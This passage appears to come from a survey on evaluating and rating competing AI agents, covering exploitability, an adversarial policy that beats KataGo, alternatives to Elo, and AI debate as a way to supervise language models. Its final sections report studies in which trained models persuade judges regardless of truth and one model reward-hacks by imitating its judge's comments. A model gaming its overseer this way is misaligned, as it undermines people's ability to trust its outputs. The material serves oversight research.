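- Moving second, it faces a total of 2 and makes its mistake, taking the total to 3. The opponent goes to 5, and the policy wins by reaching 7.

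When a perfect player moves second, the policy takes the total to 1, the opponent makes it 2, and the policy makes its mistake by going to 3. The opponent then goes to 4 and wins. When the perfect player moves first, it wins whatever the policy does. The policy therefore loses every game against a perfect player and has the maximum exploitability. It would still win every game in a pool of 50 opponents that always add 2.

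No average over a pool can rule this out. The average win rate is at least as high as the policy's worst result in the pool, and that result is at least as high as its worst against all possible opponents:

min over all opponents ≤ min over the pool ≤ average over the pool

An agent with a high average win rate can still have a worst-case win rate as low as zero. Results from a pool of opponents give only a lower limit on exploitability, which is how far the worst-case win rate falls below 50%. In the 50-agent round robin of Exploding Kittens, for example, the top-rated agent's lowest win rate against any opponent was 37%, so its exploitability is at least about 13 points. The later playoff winner's lowest was 49%, so its exploitability is at least about 1 point. The true values could be far higher, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat either agent.

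In games too large to solve, evaluators approximate the best response by freezing the policy and training a new one, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary's win rate is only a lower limit on the best response's win rate, since a better-trained adversary might win more often. If the adversary fails, the policy may be robust, or the training may have been too short or used the wrong method.

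### An adversary for KataGo

The best-known example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human when it searches enough positions per move. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary on games against it. When searching for a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

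The adversary doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs beat it easily. It wins by luring KataGo into building a group of stones that closes into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it can no longer save the stones. Human experts have learned this strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat strong Go programs. The same adversary also beat other superhuman programs that it wasn't trained against, though less often.

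KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle with very lopsided results. An ordinary rating list would barely show KataGo's weakness. If KataGo won 90% of its games against 49 other programs, adding the adversary as a fiftieth opponent would lower its average win rate only to about 88%.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on hand-made positions that contain the ring pattern. The second was to train an adversary against KataGo, then KataGo against that adversary, and repeat this for several rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

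Some of the defended programs held up well against known adversaries, but none withstood a new adversary trained specifically against it. The old adversaries are another fixed pool of opponents, so a program that has trained on their attacks can do well against them and still be easy to exploit. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. This suggests that the defended networks had learned to handle particular versions of the trap but still couldn't judge ring-shaped groups in general.

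## Alternatives to one rating per policy

An adversary like the one that beats KataGo barely changes a rating list, and adding a few clones can put the wrong policy at the top. Other ways of summarising a pool each fix some of these faults but have their own drawbacks. Two pools from earlier sections are useful for testing them. In the cycle, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each in 80% of games. In the transitive pool, A beats B and C in 55% of games and B beats C in 95%, yet B gets the highest Elo rating.

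### Publishing the matrix

The simplest alternative is to print the win-rate matrix with the number of games behind each entry. Two extra columns make it easier to read:

1. For each policy, find the lowest win rate in its row, leaving out the diagonal.
2. Count the entries in the row above 50%, which gives the number of opponents the policy beats.

| | Average win rate | Lowest win rate | Opponents beaten |
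|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 45% | 1 |
| C | 25% | 5% | 0 |

A reader can now see that B scores the most points and that A beats everyone.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) published such a matrix in *Game Arena* for ten language models that played two-player poker, with 20,000 hands per pair. They ranked the models by average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (a big blind is a forced bet). GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6 and won 57% to 76% of its matches against each opponent. Grok 4 came third with 27.1, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its rank came largely from its results against opponents like GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin but beat Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

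Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because winnings depend on the size of a victory and match results don't. Some of it may be luck. If a match is one episode of 100 hands, each entry is based on 200 matches and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The matrix makes no assumption about the pool, but it grows quickly (Plomecka and colleagues' 39 models have 741 pairings) and can't predict the result of an unplayed pairing. Its lowest entry is also biased downwards. A policy that truly wins 60% of its games against each of 49 opponents will have a lowest measured win rate of about 55% after 500 games per pair. As with picking the best checkpoint, the remedy is to play new games for the selected pairing and report only those. Counting the opponents beaten has a different weakness, because nine clones of a weak policy count as nine victories.

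### Several numbers per policy

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, keeps the ordinary rating r and gives each policy two more numbers, a and b. The predicted win rate is

P(i beats j) = σ(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) converts log-odds into a probability. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of everything inside the brackets, so the two win rates still sum to 1. The ratings here are on the natural-log scale. The online version works like ordinary Elo:

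1. Give every policy a rating of zero and small random values of a and b.
2. After each game, calculate the error e, which is i's actual score minus its predicted score.
3. Raise r<sub>i</sub> and lower r<sub>j</sub> by a step size times e.
4. Change a<sub>i</sub> by the step size times e × b<sub>j</sub>, and b<sub>i</sub> by the step size times −e × a<sub>j</sub>. Change b<sub>j</sub> and a<sub>j</sub> in the same way, using e × a<sub>i</sub> and −e × b<sub>i</sub>.

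An evaluator can add more pairs like a and b if the pool has more complicated cycles.

Multidimensional Elo came within five percentage points of every observed win rate among the three Go programs that form a cycle, whereas ordinary Elo was off by 18 to 33 points. But the method used 24 numbers to describe the 28 pairings among the eight programs, so a close fit isn't surprising.

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and use only a pair of numbers, u and v:

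P(i beats j) = σ(u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>u<sub>j</sub>)

They call this a disc game. Each policy is a point in the plane, and it beats the policies that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, as seen from the origin. The rock-paper-scissors cycle is three points spaced evenly around a circle:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.265 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.633 | 1.096 |
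| Paper | −0.633 | −1.096 |

For rock against scissors the formula gives 1.265 × 1.096 − 0 × (−0.633) = 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 80%. The other two pairings also come to 80%.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a disc game is either entirely transitive or entirely cyclic, apart from borderline cases. It is cyclic if the origin lies inside the polygon that encloses the points, and transitive if it lies outside. In a transitive disc game, one can choose the coordinates so that every v is positive, and the formula becomes

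P(i beats j) = σ(v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>(u<sub>i</sub>/v<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>/v<sub>j</sub>))

They call u/v the policy's strength and v its consistency. The stronger policy always wins more often, and consistency determines by how much. Ordinary Elo is the special case in which every v is 1. These values reproduce the transitive pool:

| | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.01 | 0.10 |
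| B | 1.19 | 2.47 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 |

A now ranks first, and its low consistency means that its games are close against any opponent. A single disc can fit any three policies exactly, so a useful test needs a larger pool with some results hidden.

The full method, the disc decomposition, adds up several disc games. It first finds the pair of u and v values that best explains the matrix, then a second pair that explains what remains, and so on. To test it, Bertrand and colleagues constructed pools by blending the log-odds of an additive pool with those of a cyclic one. They hid 20% of the entries and predicted them from the rest. These are the typical errors in percentage points (the square roots of the published mean squared errors):

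| Additive share of the blend | Elo | One disc | Two discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A single disc gives each policy two numbers. It barely improves on Elo when the results in a pool are mostly additive with some cycles, which is probably the most common case, because one disc can't represent transitive and cyclic results at once. The evaluator then needs two discs, or four numbers per policy.

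Bertrand and colleagues ran the same test on the matrices of game-playing agents that Czarnecki and colleagues had collected. On average, the disc decomposition predicted the hidden entries better than Elo did, and better than multidimensional Elo did while using fewer numbers per policy. The improvement was largest in strongly cyclic games such as Blotto and a three-card form of poker. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, using more numbers per policy didn't improve the predictions, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this. In pools with purely random results, the extra numbers made the predictions worse because the model fitted the noise.

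The gains may not carry over to records with few games per player, where ordinary Elo usually beat richer models in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) also reports that multidimensional Elo routinely does worse than Elo in practice, and blames this largely on incorrect use. It describes four pitfalls:

- **Identical starting values.** If every a and b starts at zero, step 4 multiplies by zero forever and the method never learns a cycle. With two or more pairs per policy, even identical non-zero values confine the method to the simplest kind of cycle. Random starting values avoid both problems.
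- **Feedback.** The size of each step depends on the opponent's numbers, so the numbers can explode or shrink to nothing. The guide simulates two policies with a step size of 0.9, one of which wins 60% of the games. Their numbers shrink towards zero and the prediction drifts to 50%. Dividing each step by the square root of the sum of the squares of both policies' numbers prevents this.
- **Different numbers, same predictions.** Rotating all the points around the origin changes every a and b but no win rate. Two evaluators with the same data will therefore get different numbers, and they should compare the predicted win rates instead.
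- **Too few pairings.** Three pairings are enough to connect four policies for ordinary Elo. With one extra pair of numbers per policy, even four pairings in a ring leave the two missing win rates undetermined.

With these corrections, the guide's method learned the 80% cycle in about 1,000 simulated games among three players. The guide doesn't test the corrected version on real tournaments, so its explanation for the poor results remains a hypothesis.

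Giving each policy several numbers doesn't solve the problem of clones either. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that adding copies of a policy can still manipulate multidimensional Elo. The same should apply to the disc decomposition whenever its fit is imperfect, because each copy adds another row of results to fit.

### Rating against an equilibrium mixture

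Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, removes the effect of clones by changing which opponents count. Imagine two people who each secretly choose a policy from the pool and let the two policies play. Each may choose at random, with a probability for every policy, which we can call a mixture. At a Nash equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing mixture. Nash averaging rates each policy by its results against that mixture:

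1. Convert every win rate into log-odds or, equivalently, into a lead in Elo points.
2. Find a mixture against which no policy in the pool has a positive average lead. Standard linear-programming software does this.
3. If several mixtures qualify, choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly. There is always exactly one.
4. Rate each policy by its average lead against the mixture.

The best possible rating is zero, and every policy in the mixture gets it. In the cycle, an 80% win rate is a lead of 241 points, and the mixture contains each policy with probability one third. If someone adds a clone of paper, the two copies share paper's third:

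| | Share before | Rating before | Share after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Clone of paper | – | – | 1/6 | 0 |

Rock's average lead after the change is 241 × 1/3 − 241 × 1/6 − 241 × 1/6 = 0, as before. The same holds for any exact clone, because moving probability from a policy to its copy doesn't change any policy's average lead. The ordinary fit, by contrast, put scissors 106 points above rock once paper had a clone.

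Nash averaging does less well on the transitive pool. A beats both others, so the mixture is A alone. B and C are each 35 points behind A, so both are rated −35, although B beats C in 95% of games. Policies outside the mixture have no weight, so beating them does not raise a policy's rating.

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) discusses remedies for a related problem, in which policies outside the mixture have no defined rating. One is to remove the dominant policies and rate the rest again, which here gives the order A, B, C. Another is to use an approximate equilibrium that keeps a little probability on every policy. The paper also defends ties among policies in a cycle, arguing that a rating shouldn't separate policies when none is better than the others. That argument is persuasive for rock, paper and scissors but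 doesn't apply to the tie between B and C.

The same issue is more serious when policies are rated on tasks instead of against each other. Balduzzi and colleagues applied their method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, using the equilibrium to weight the games as well as the agents. Human players tied with the best agents, and they took this as a sign that the benchmark has too many games that suit current agents. Lanctot and colleagues object that the equilibrium weights the games adversarially, so a handful of games can decide the result even when there is a lot of other data.

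Ratings from Nash averaging can also jump when a win rate barely changes. In the same cycle, suppose rock now wins 50.6% of its games against paper. Rock then beats both opponents, so the mixture is rock alone and scissors gets a rating of −241. If rock instead wins 49.4%, the three policies form a cycle again, the mixture is about half rock and half paper with 1% scissors, and scissors gets a rating of zero. Telling these two cases apart would take about 27,000 games between rock and paper.

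Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps, but reply that a mixture no policy beats remains almost unbeatable after a small change in the results. Here, if rock turns out to win only 49.4% of its games against paper, the mixture of rock alone is just four Elo points worse than its best opponent. This is reassuring for choosing a strong policy or team of policies, but not for publishing stable ratings.

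### More than two players

*α-Rank*, which dates from 2019, rates policies by imitating evolution. In its simplest form, with two players, it works like this:

1. Start with a population that all uses one policy.
2. Pick another policy at random. If it beats the current one, the whole population switches to it.
3. Repeat step 2 indefinitely. Each policy's rating is the share of time for which the population uses it.

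The parameter α determines how strictly step 2 follows the results, and these steps describe the limit of a very large α. A set of linear equations gives the shares directly, so evaluators don't need to simulate the process. In games with more players, each player has a separate population. According to Marris and colleagues, α-Rank's main advantages are that it gives a unique answer and is efficient to compute, even in these games.

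Under α-Rank, each policy in the cycle holds the population a third of the time. Adding a clone of paper changes the shares to 20% for rock, 40% for scissors, and 20% for each copy of paper, because either copy can replace rock and scissors can replace either copy. α-Rank is therefore not clone-proof. In the transitive pool, it gives A all of the time, so it doesn't separate B from C. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) used α-Rank alongside Elo and Davidson's model in a tournament of AI agents, because a single scale can't represent cycles.

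*Deviation ratings* extend clone-proof rating to any number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, start with a coordinator who draws a combination of policies, one for each player, from known probabilities. The deviation gain of a policy is how much a player's average payoff would rise if that player ignored the draw and always used that policy. If no policy has a positive gain, the probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium. The ratings come from a sequence of linear programs:

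1. Find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Give every policy that is held at this largest gain that value as its rating, and fix it.
3. Repeat for the remaining policies until all of them have a rating.

Ratings are never above zero, because an equilibrium always exists. A clone adds a condition identical to one already in the program, so it doesn't change which gains are achievable. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings differ from those of Nash averaging only by a constant. The four policies in the cycle with two copies of paper therefore tie, as do B and C in the transitive pool.

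Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to language models' results on Livebench, a collection of 18 tasks. They treated it as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a task, earning more when the task separates the models. Elo and plain averages gave nearly identical ratings. Deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a tie for first, since each was especially good at a different task.

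They also tested whether ratings could guide training. Starting from eight random policies per player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies. In the one zero-sum game they tried, average payoffs and deviation ratings both moved the population towards equilibrium. In the one game they tried where interests were partly opposed, only deviation ratings did.

The method needs a lot of data because it requires a payoff for every combination of policies, and ten policies in eight seats have 100 million combinations. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced this problem with Werewolf, an eight-player game in which a hidden team of two tries to eliminate the others. They used a different equilibrium-based rating to estimate each model's contribution in each role from 31,472 games. It ranked the models in broadly the same order as a version of Elo for teams, but its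 narrower intervals separated the top models more clearly.

### Games as votes

Other methods come from voting theory and treat each game, or each task on which several policies compete, as a vote for some policies over others. A policy that beats every other policy head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner. Policy A is the Condorcet winner of the transitive pool.

Elo can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five votes. With the names changed to match the transitive pool, three votes are for the order A, B, C and two are for B, C, A. A beats both B and C 3–2, and B beats C 5–0. B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. When every pair has met equally often, Elo ratings put the policies in the same order as their point totals, so B comes first even though A is the Condorcet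 winner.

Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) puts A first by changing what the ratings try to achieve. It looks for ratings θ that contradict as few results as possible:

1. For each result in which i finished above j, add a penalty of σ((θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)/τ). The penalty is close to 0 if i's rating is much higher and close to 1 if it is much lower. The constant τ sets how sharp the change is.
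2. Adjust the ratings in small steps to reduce the total penalty, keeping each between a minimum and a maximum such as 0 and 100.
3. Sort the policies by rating.

The proof that this ranks a Condorcet winner first takes one line of algebra. Suppose A beats B in N results and loses in M. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the two penalties add up to

M + (N − M) × σ((θ<sub>B</sub> − θ<sub>A</sub>)/τ)

If N is greater than M, raising A's rating always lowers this sum. If A beats every opponent, raising its rating lowers all the sums that involve it, so the best ratings put A at the maximum. The Elo fit instead stops raising A's rating once A's expected total equals its actual total.

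The guarantee applies to the best possible ratings, and adjusting ratings in small steps may not find them. In tests on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, SCO ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases where one existed, with up to 500 candidates.

On sparse data, SCO has a modest advantage. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments among 20 agents and found that SCO came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. They also ranked 52,958 people from 28,049 games of the seven-player board game Diplomacy and tested the rankings on 3,000 other games. Of the 21 pairs of players in each game, two versions of SCO put 8.05 to 8.10 in the wrong order on average, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 expected from random guessing. The SCO error figures are slightly too low because they come from the point in the optimisation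 where the error on the test games was lowest.

SCO gives an order but no win rates, and it handles cycles badly. In the rock-paper-scissors pool, three orders each contradict one pairing, so they are equally good and the result depends on chance. Adding a clone of paper makes scissors, paper, rock the best order, because it still contradicts only one pairing while the others now contradict two. SCO, like Elo, is therefore not clone-proof.

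*Maximal lotteries* don't have this problem. They use the same calculation as Nash averaging, except that the payoff is the margin, the share of wins minus the share of losses, instead of the log-odds. The output is the equilibrium mixture itself. Lanctot and colleagues' earlier study compared nine voting methods on three properties:

- A Condorcet winner always comes first.
- Clones don't change the result.
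- If two separate sets of votes have the same winner, so does their combination.

No method that always returns a fixed winner can have both the first and third properties. Maximal lotteries have all three because they return probabilities. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues repeatedly find a mixture and remove its policies, as Czarnecki and colleagues did to sort pools into layers. This ranks the transitive pool as A, then B, then C, and puts all four policies in the cycle with a clone into a single group, which shows that they form a cycle.

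Clones remain a problem when an algorithm chooses the games as it goes along. Lanctot and colleagues compared 17 such algorithms on a set of eight agents. When they added eight clones to the set, the ranking errors generally rose, most of all for the top three places.

Maximal lotteries also share a weakness with Nash averaging, in that a tiny change in the data can shift the mixture a long way. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three language models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Among Spanish speakers, the results are the same except that model 3 beats model 1 with 80% of the votes, which creates a cycle. If slightly more than half of the votes come from English speakers, the lottery always chooses model 1. If slightly fewer than half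 do, it chooses models 1 and 3 about equally often.

Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst win rate over all groups and opponents. In the example, the robust lottery chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of votes in either language against any model, whereas model 1 wins 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. On real votes from Arena, split into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery chose among four models and had a much higher worst-case win rate. For game-playing policies, the groups could be maps or openings.

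A drawback is that someone has to choose the groups. Both kinds of lottery also need a fairly complete matrix, because a pair that never met counts as tied under Khalaf and colleagues' definition. In Lanctot and colleagues' simulated tournaments with many missing pairs, maximal lotteries were among the least accurate methods.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Clone-proof | Shows cycles | Predicts win rates | Data needed |
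|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Elo rating | no | no | yes, if the pool is additive | enough games to connect the pool |
| Win-rate matrix | each entry is, the number of opponents beaten isn't | yes | only for pairs that have played | many games for every pair |
| Multidimensional Elo | no | yes | yes | more pairings than Elo |
| Disc decomposition | no | yes | yes | more pairings than Elo |
| Nash averaging | yes | as ties | no | a nearly complete matrix |
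| α-Rank | no | as shared time | no | the winner of every pairing |
| Deviation ratings | yes | as ties | no | a payoff for every combination |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | as groups | no | a nearly complete matrix |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | no | no | only the likely winner | works with many pairs missing |

No method in the table is both clone-proof and able to predict unplayed pairings. An evaluator who needs forecasts should hold out some results and check whether the extra parameters in multidimensional Elo or the disc decomposition predict them better than plain Elo does. An evaluator who must name the best policy in a pool with many checkpoints is better off with Nash averaging or a maximal lottery, and should repeat the calculation on bootstrap samples to see whether the mixture changes sharply. Ratings alone can't be used to recover the full matrix, but in a two-player game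 every other row of the table can be calculated from the matrix and its game counts.

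## When a judge decides the winner

The rules of chess or Connect Four determine who won, so the methods above can treat each result as a fact. In an AI debate, two language models defend opposite answers to a question over a few rounds. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then reads the transcript and picks an answer, and the debater that defended it wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, in which case the debater with the true answer should usually win.

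A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, so a rating fitted to these win rates measures how well the debater persuades that judge. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know the true answers, so evaluators can rate debaters on questions whose answers they can't check. To test whether higher-rated debaters also lead the judge to the truth, evaluators need questions with known answers.

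### Exchanging answers and reading order

Two things besides skill affect the verdict. One answer is often easier to defend, for instance because it is true. Language models that act as judges also tend to favour an argument because of its position in the transcript. An evaluator can correct for both in the same way as for colours in chess:

1. The debaters debate each question twice and exchange answers for the second debate.
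2. The judge reads each transcript twice, and the two debaters' arguments trade places for the second reading.

The first correction needs a new debate, while the second needs only a new verdict. Together they give four verdicts per question. Suppose debater A is 100 Elo points more persuasive than B, the correct answer is worth 120 points to whoever defends it, and the first position is worth 60:

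| A defends | A's position | A's effective lead | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | first | 280 | 83% |
| the correct answer | second | 160 | 72% |
| the incorrect answer | first | 40 | 56% |
| the incorrect answer | second | −80 | 39% |

A's average win rate is 62%, a lead of 87 Elo points. This is slightly below 100 because averaging over sides shrinks a lead. If the debaters swap answers but A always comes first, A appears to lead by 143 points. If A always defends the correct answer and only the reading order changes, the apparent lead is 214 points.

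Swapping the reading order works only if both debaters write each round at the same time, without seeing the other's new argument. In a sequential debate the second speaker replies to the first, so reversing the order would put replies before the arguments they answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested both formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. In sequential debates the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one of the pairings. Letting each debater open half the debates balances this advantage, but each individual verdict is still biased.

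Evaluators of written arguments also use the second correction. In *ARGUS* (2026), a judge model scores each pair of arguments in both orders, and the program averages the scores. It counts a win only if the averages differ by more than half a point out of ten, so that small differences don't move the Elo ratings.

Neither exchange corrects for a judge's preference for long arguments, because a wordy debater is wordy in all four verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that ratings rose with length. They then asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

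### Rating twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues developed the rating method that later debate studies adapted. Their debaters answered comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge had to rely on what they told it. An automatic checker marked every quotation that matched the story word for word.

The 20 debaters came from four language models. Some versions wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive, and others revised their drafts after criticism. Four rounds of Swiss pairing produced 40 matches, each over 291 questions. The debaters swapped answers within each match, giving 80 win rates, and GPT-4-Turbo judged every transcript in both orders. The ratings minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. This criterion differs slightly from the maximum-likelihood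 fit described earlier.

Because Khan and colleagues knew the right answers, they could also give each debater two further ratings, C for defending correct answers and I for defending incorrect ones. These work like the separate attacking and defending ratings in asymmetric games. When debater i has the correct answer and debater j the incorrect one, i's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((I<sub>j</sub> − C<sub>i</sub>)/400))

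When a debater plays a copy of itself, i and j are the same, and this formula gives the judge's accuracy, which is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. This accuracy depends only on the gap C − I.

The gap was positive, and it was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then measured accuracy directly by having copies of each debater debate 400 other questions, and accuracy also rose with the rating. When copies of one of the strongest debaters argued, the model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without a debate.

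### Why a better debater need not help the judge

The arithmetic of ratings doesn't guarantee this result. Take two invented debaters:

| | C | I | Win rate against the other | Judge's accuracy when copies debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 31% | 76% |
| B | 150 | 150 | 69% | 50% |

B persuades the judge more often whichever answer it defends, so any tournament would rank it first. But B is equally good at defending true and false answers, so a judge who hears two copies of it debate does no better than chance. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters improved more on correct answers than on incorrect ones, but this may not hold for other debaters, stories, or judges.

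In consultancy, a single model argues alone and the judge may ask it questions. The evaluator has the consultant defend the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one the other half, so a consultant that always convinces the judge leaves the judge right only 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

The judge's accuracy can also rise because debaters concede. Language models trained to be honest often do this when they have to defend a false answer, which makes the judge's choice easy. If a debater conceded every time, accuracy would be 100%, but the debater would be no help with questions it got wrong itself. Khan and colleagues therefore used ratings instead of accuracy to choose between versions of their debaters' instructions, since a debater that concedes loses half its debates and gets a low rating.

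Truth's advantage also depends on evidence. When debaters could argue but not use the checked quotations, judges were less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Khan and colleagues also tried debate on ten standard question sets, with a judge that was the same model as the debaters and had the same information. On nine of them, debate did worse than having the model answer directly.

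### Training debaters to win

Picking the best of several drafts changes a debater's output but not the model itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about the same kind of stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts, and it gave a confidence with each choice.

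Arnesen and colleagues rated the checkpoints in a round robin. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers between debates, with the reading order chosen at random. A checkpoint won a question if the judge's average confidence in its answers over the two debates exceeded 50%. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in a checkpoint's answer when it defends the correct one and 15% when it defends the incorrect one. The average is 52.5%, so the checkpoint wins, although the verdicts are split 1–1. This definition uses more information than the verdicts alone, but it requires a judge whose confidence is well calibrated. The untrained GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, which is one reason they trained their own version.

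Arnesen and colleagues converted the Elo ratings into each checkpoint's expected win rate against an average opponent from the pool. This rate rose from 31% for the initial model to 67% for the fully trained one, a gain of 262 Elo points. That gain implies that the trained model beats the initial one 82% of the time, and they report 82.5%.

Judges were also more accurate with copies of the trained model than with copies of the initial one. The gain was only 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the model's rating had risen by 262 points. If each accuracy figure came from 433 independent verdicts, the difference would have a margin of error of about ±6 points. The published significance test gives much stronger evidence of a difference (p < 10<sup>−6</sup>), presumably because it compares results on the same questions.

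A second model, the consultant, was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Its win rate also rose, from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial model did, while the consultant quoted less and mostly reused the quotations from its first speech in its second.

Rebuttal seems to have mattered little, although Irving and his colleagues expected it to provide much of debate's benefit. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right in 77% of debates. When it instead read speeches side by side from two consultants who had not seen each other's, it was right 75% of the time. Its accuracy was the same in one-round debates, which allowed no replies, as in two-round debates. The judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers.

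Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, so training hadn't merely taught them the quirks of one judge. The correlation for the consultants was 0.51.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In these experiments a debater "lies" when it defends the answer marked incorrect, whatever it believes. Carro and colleagues (2025) separated belief from correctness by using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. They asked four models 300 questions, repeating each one several times in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers stayed the same, and treated those answers as the model's beliefs.

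All four models then played a round robin with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The judge gave 24 verdicts per question, one for each combination of six pairings, two assignments of answers and two reading orders. Each model received one rating for defending its own belief and another for arguing against that belief. All four had a higher rating when they defended their beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

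The judge's preference for certain answers could also explain this result. On average, the judge chose the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on a question, no matter who defended it. If the debaters' beliefs tend to match the judge's, which is plausible for models trained in similar ways, a model that defends its belief is also defending the answer the judge prefers. Exchanging answers removes the effect of that preference from a model's overall rating, because each model gets the favoured answer equally often, but not from a comparison between a model's two ratings. To separate the two explanations, the analysis would have to compare models that disagree about a question, or control for the judge's opinion.

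The format affected the order of the weaker models:

| | Both write at once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | +111 | +108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +13 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −35 | −60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88 | −54 |

GPT-4o leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 53 points in the first column and trails it by 6 in the second. With only 145 questions, a 6-point gap is too small to establish a reversal, but most of GPT-4o's advantage is gone.

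Carro and colleagues' main result was that models won more debates when arguing for their beliefs. The result reversed when they showed GPT-5-chat two individual arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against, and asked which was clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's belief. So a model can win more debates with arguments that another judge, reading them outside the debate, considers worse.

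### Persuading the judge that gives the rewards

The difference between persuasion and truth matters more during training, because the model is rewarded whenever it convinces the judge, for good or bad reasons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured both persuasion and correctness during training on competition-style mathematics problems. A model proposed a solution, and a fixed, weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The researchers could check the answers, but the training used only the judge's votes.

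When the model worked alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell after an early peak. It had learned to write comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak:

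| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
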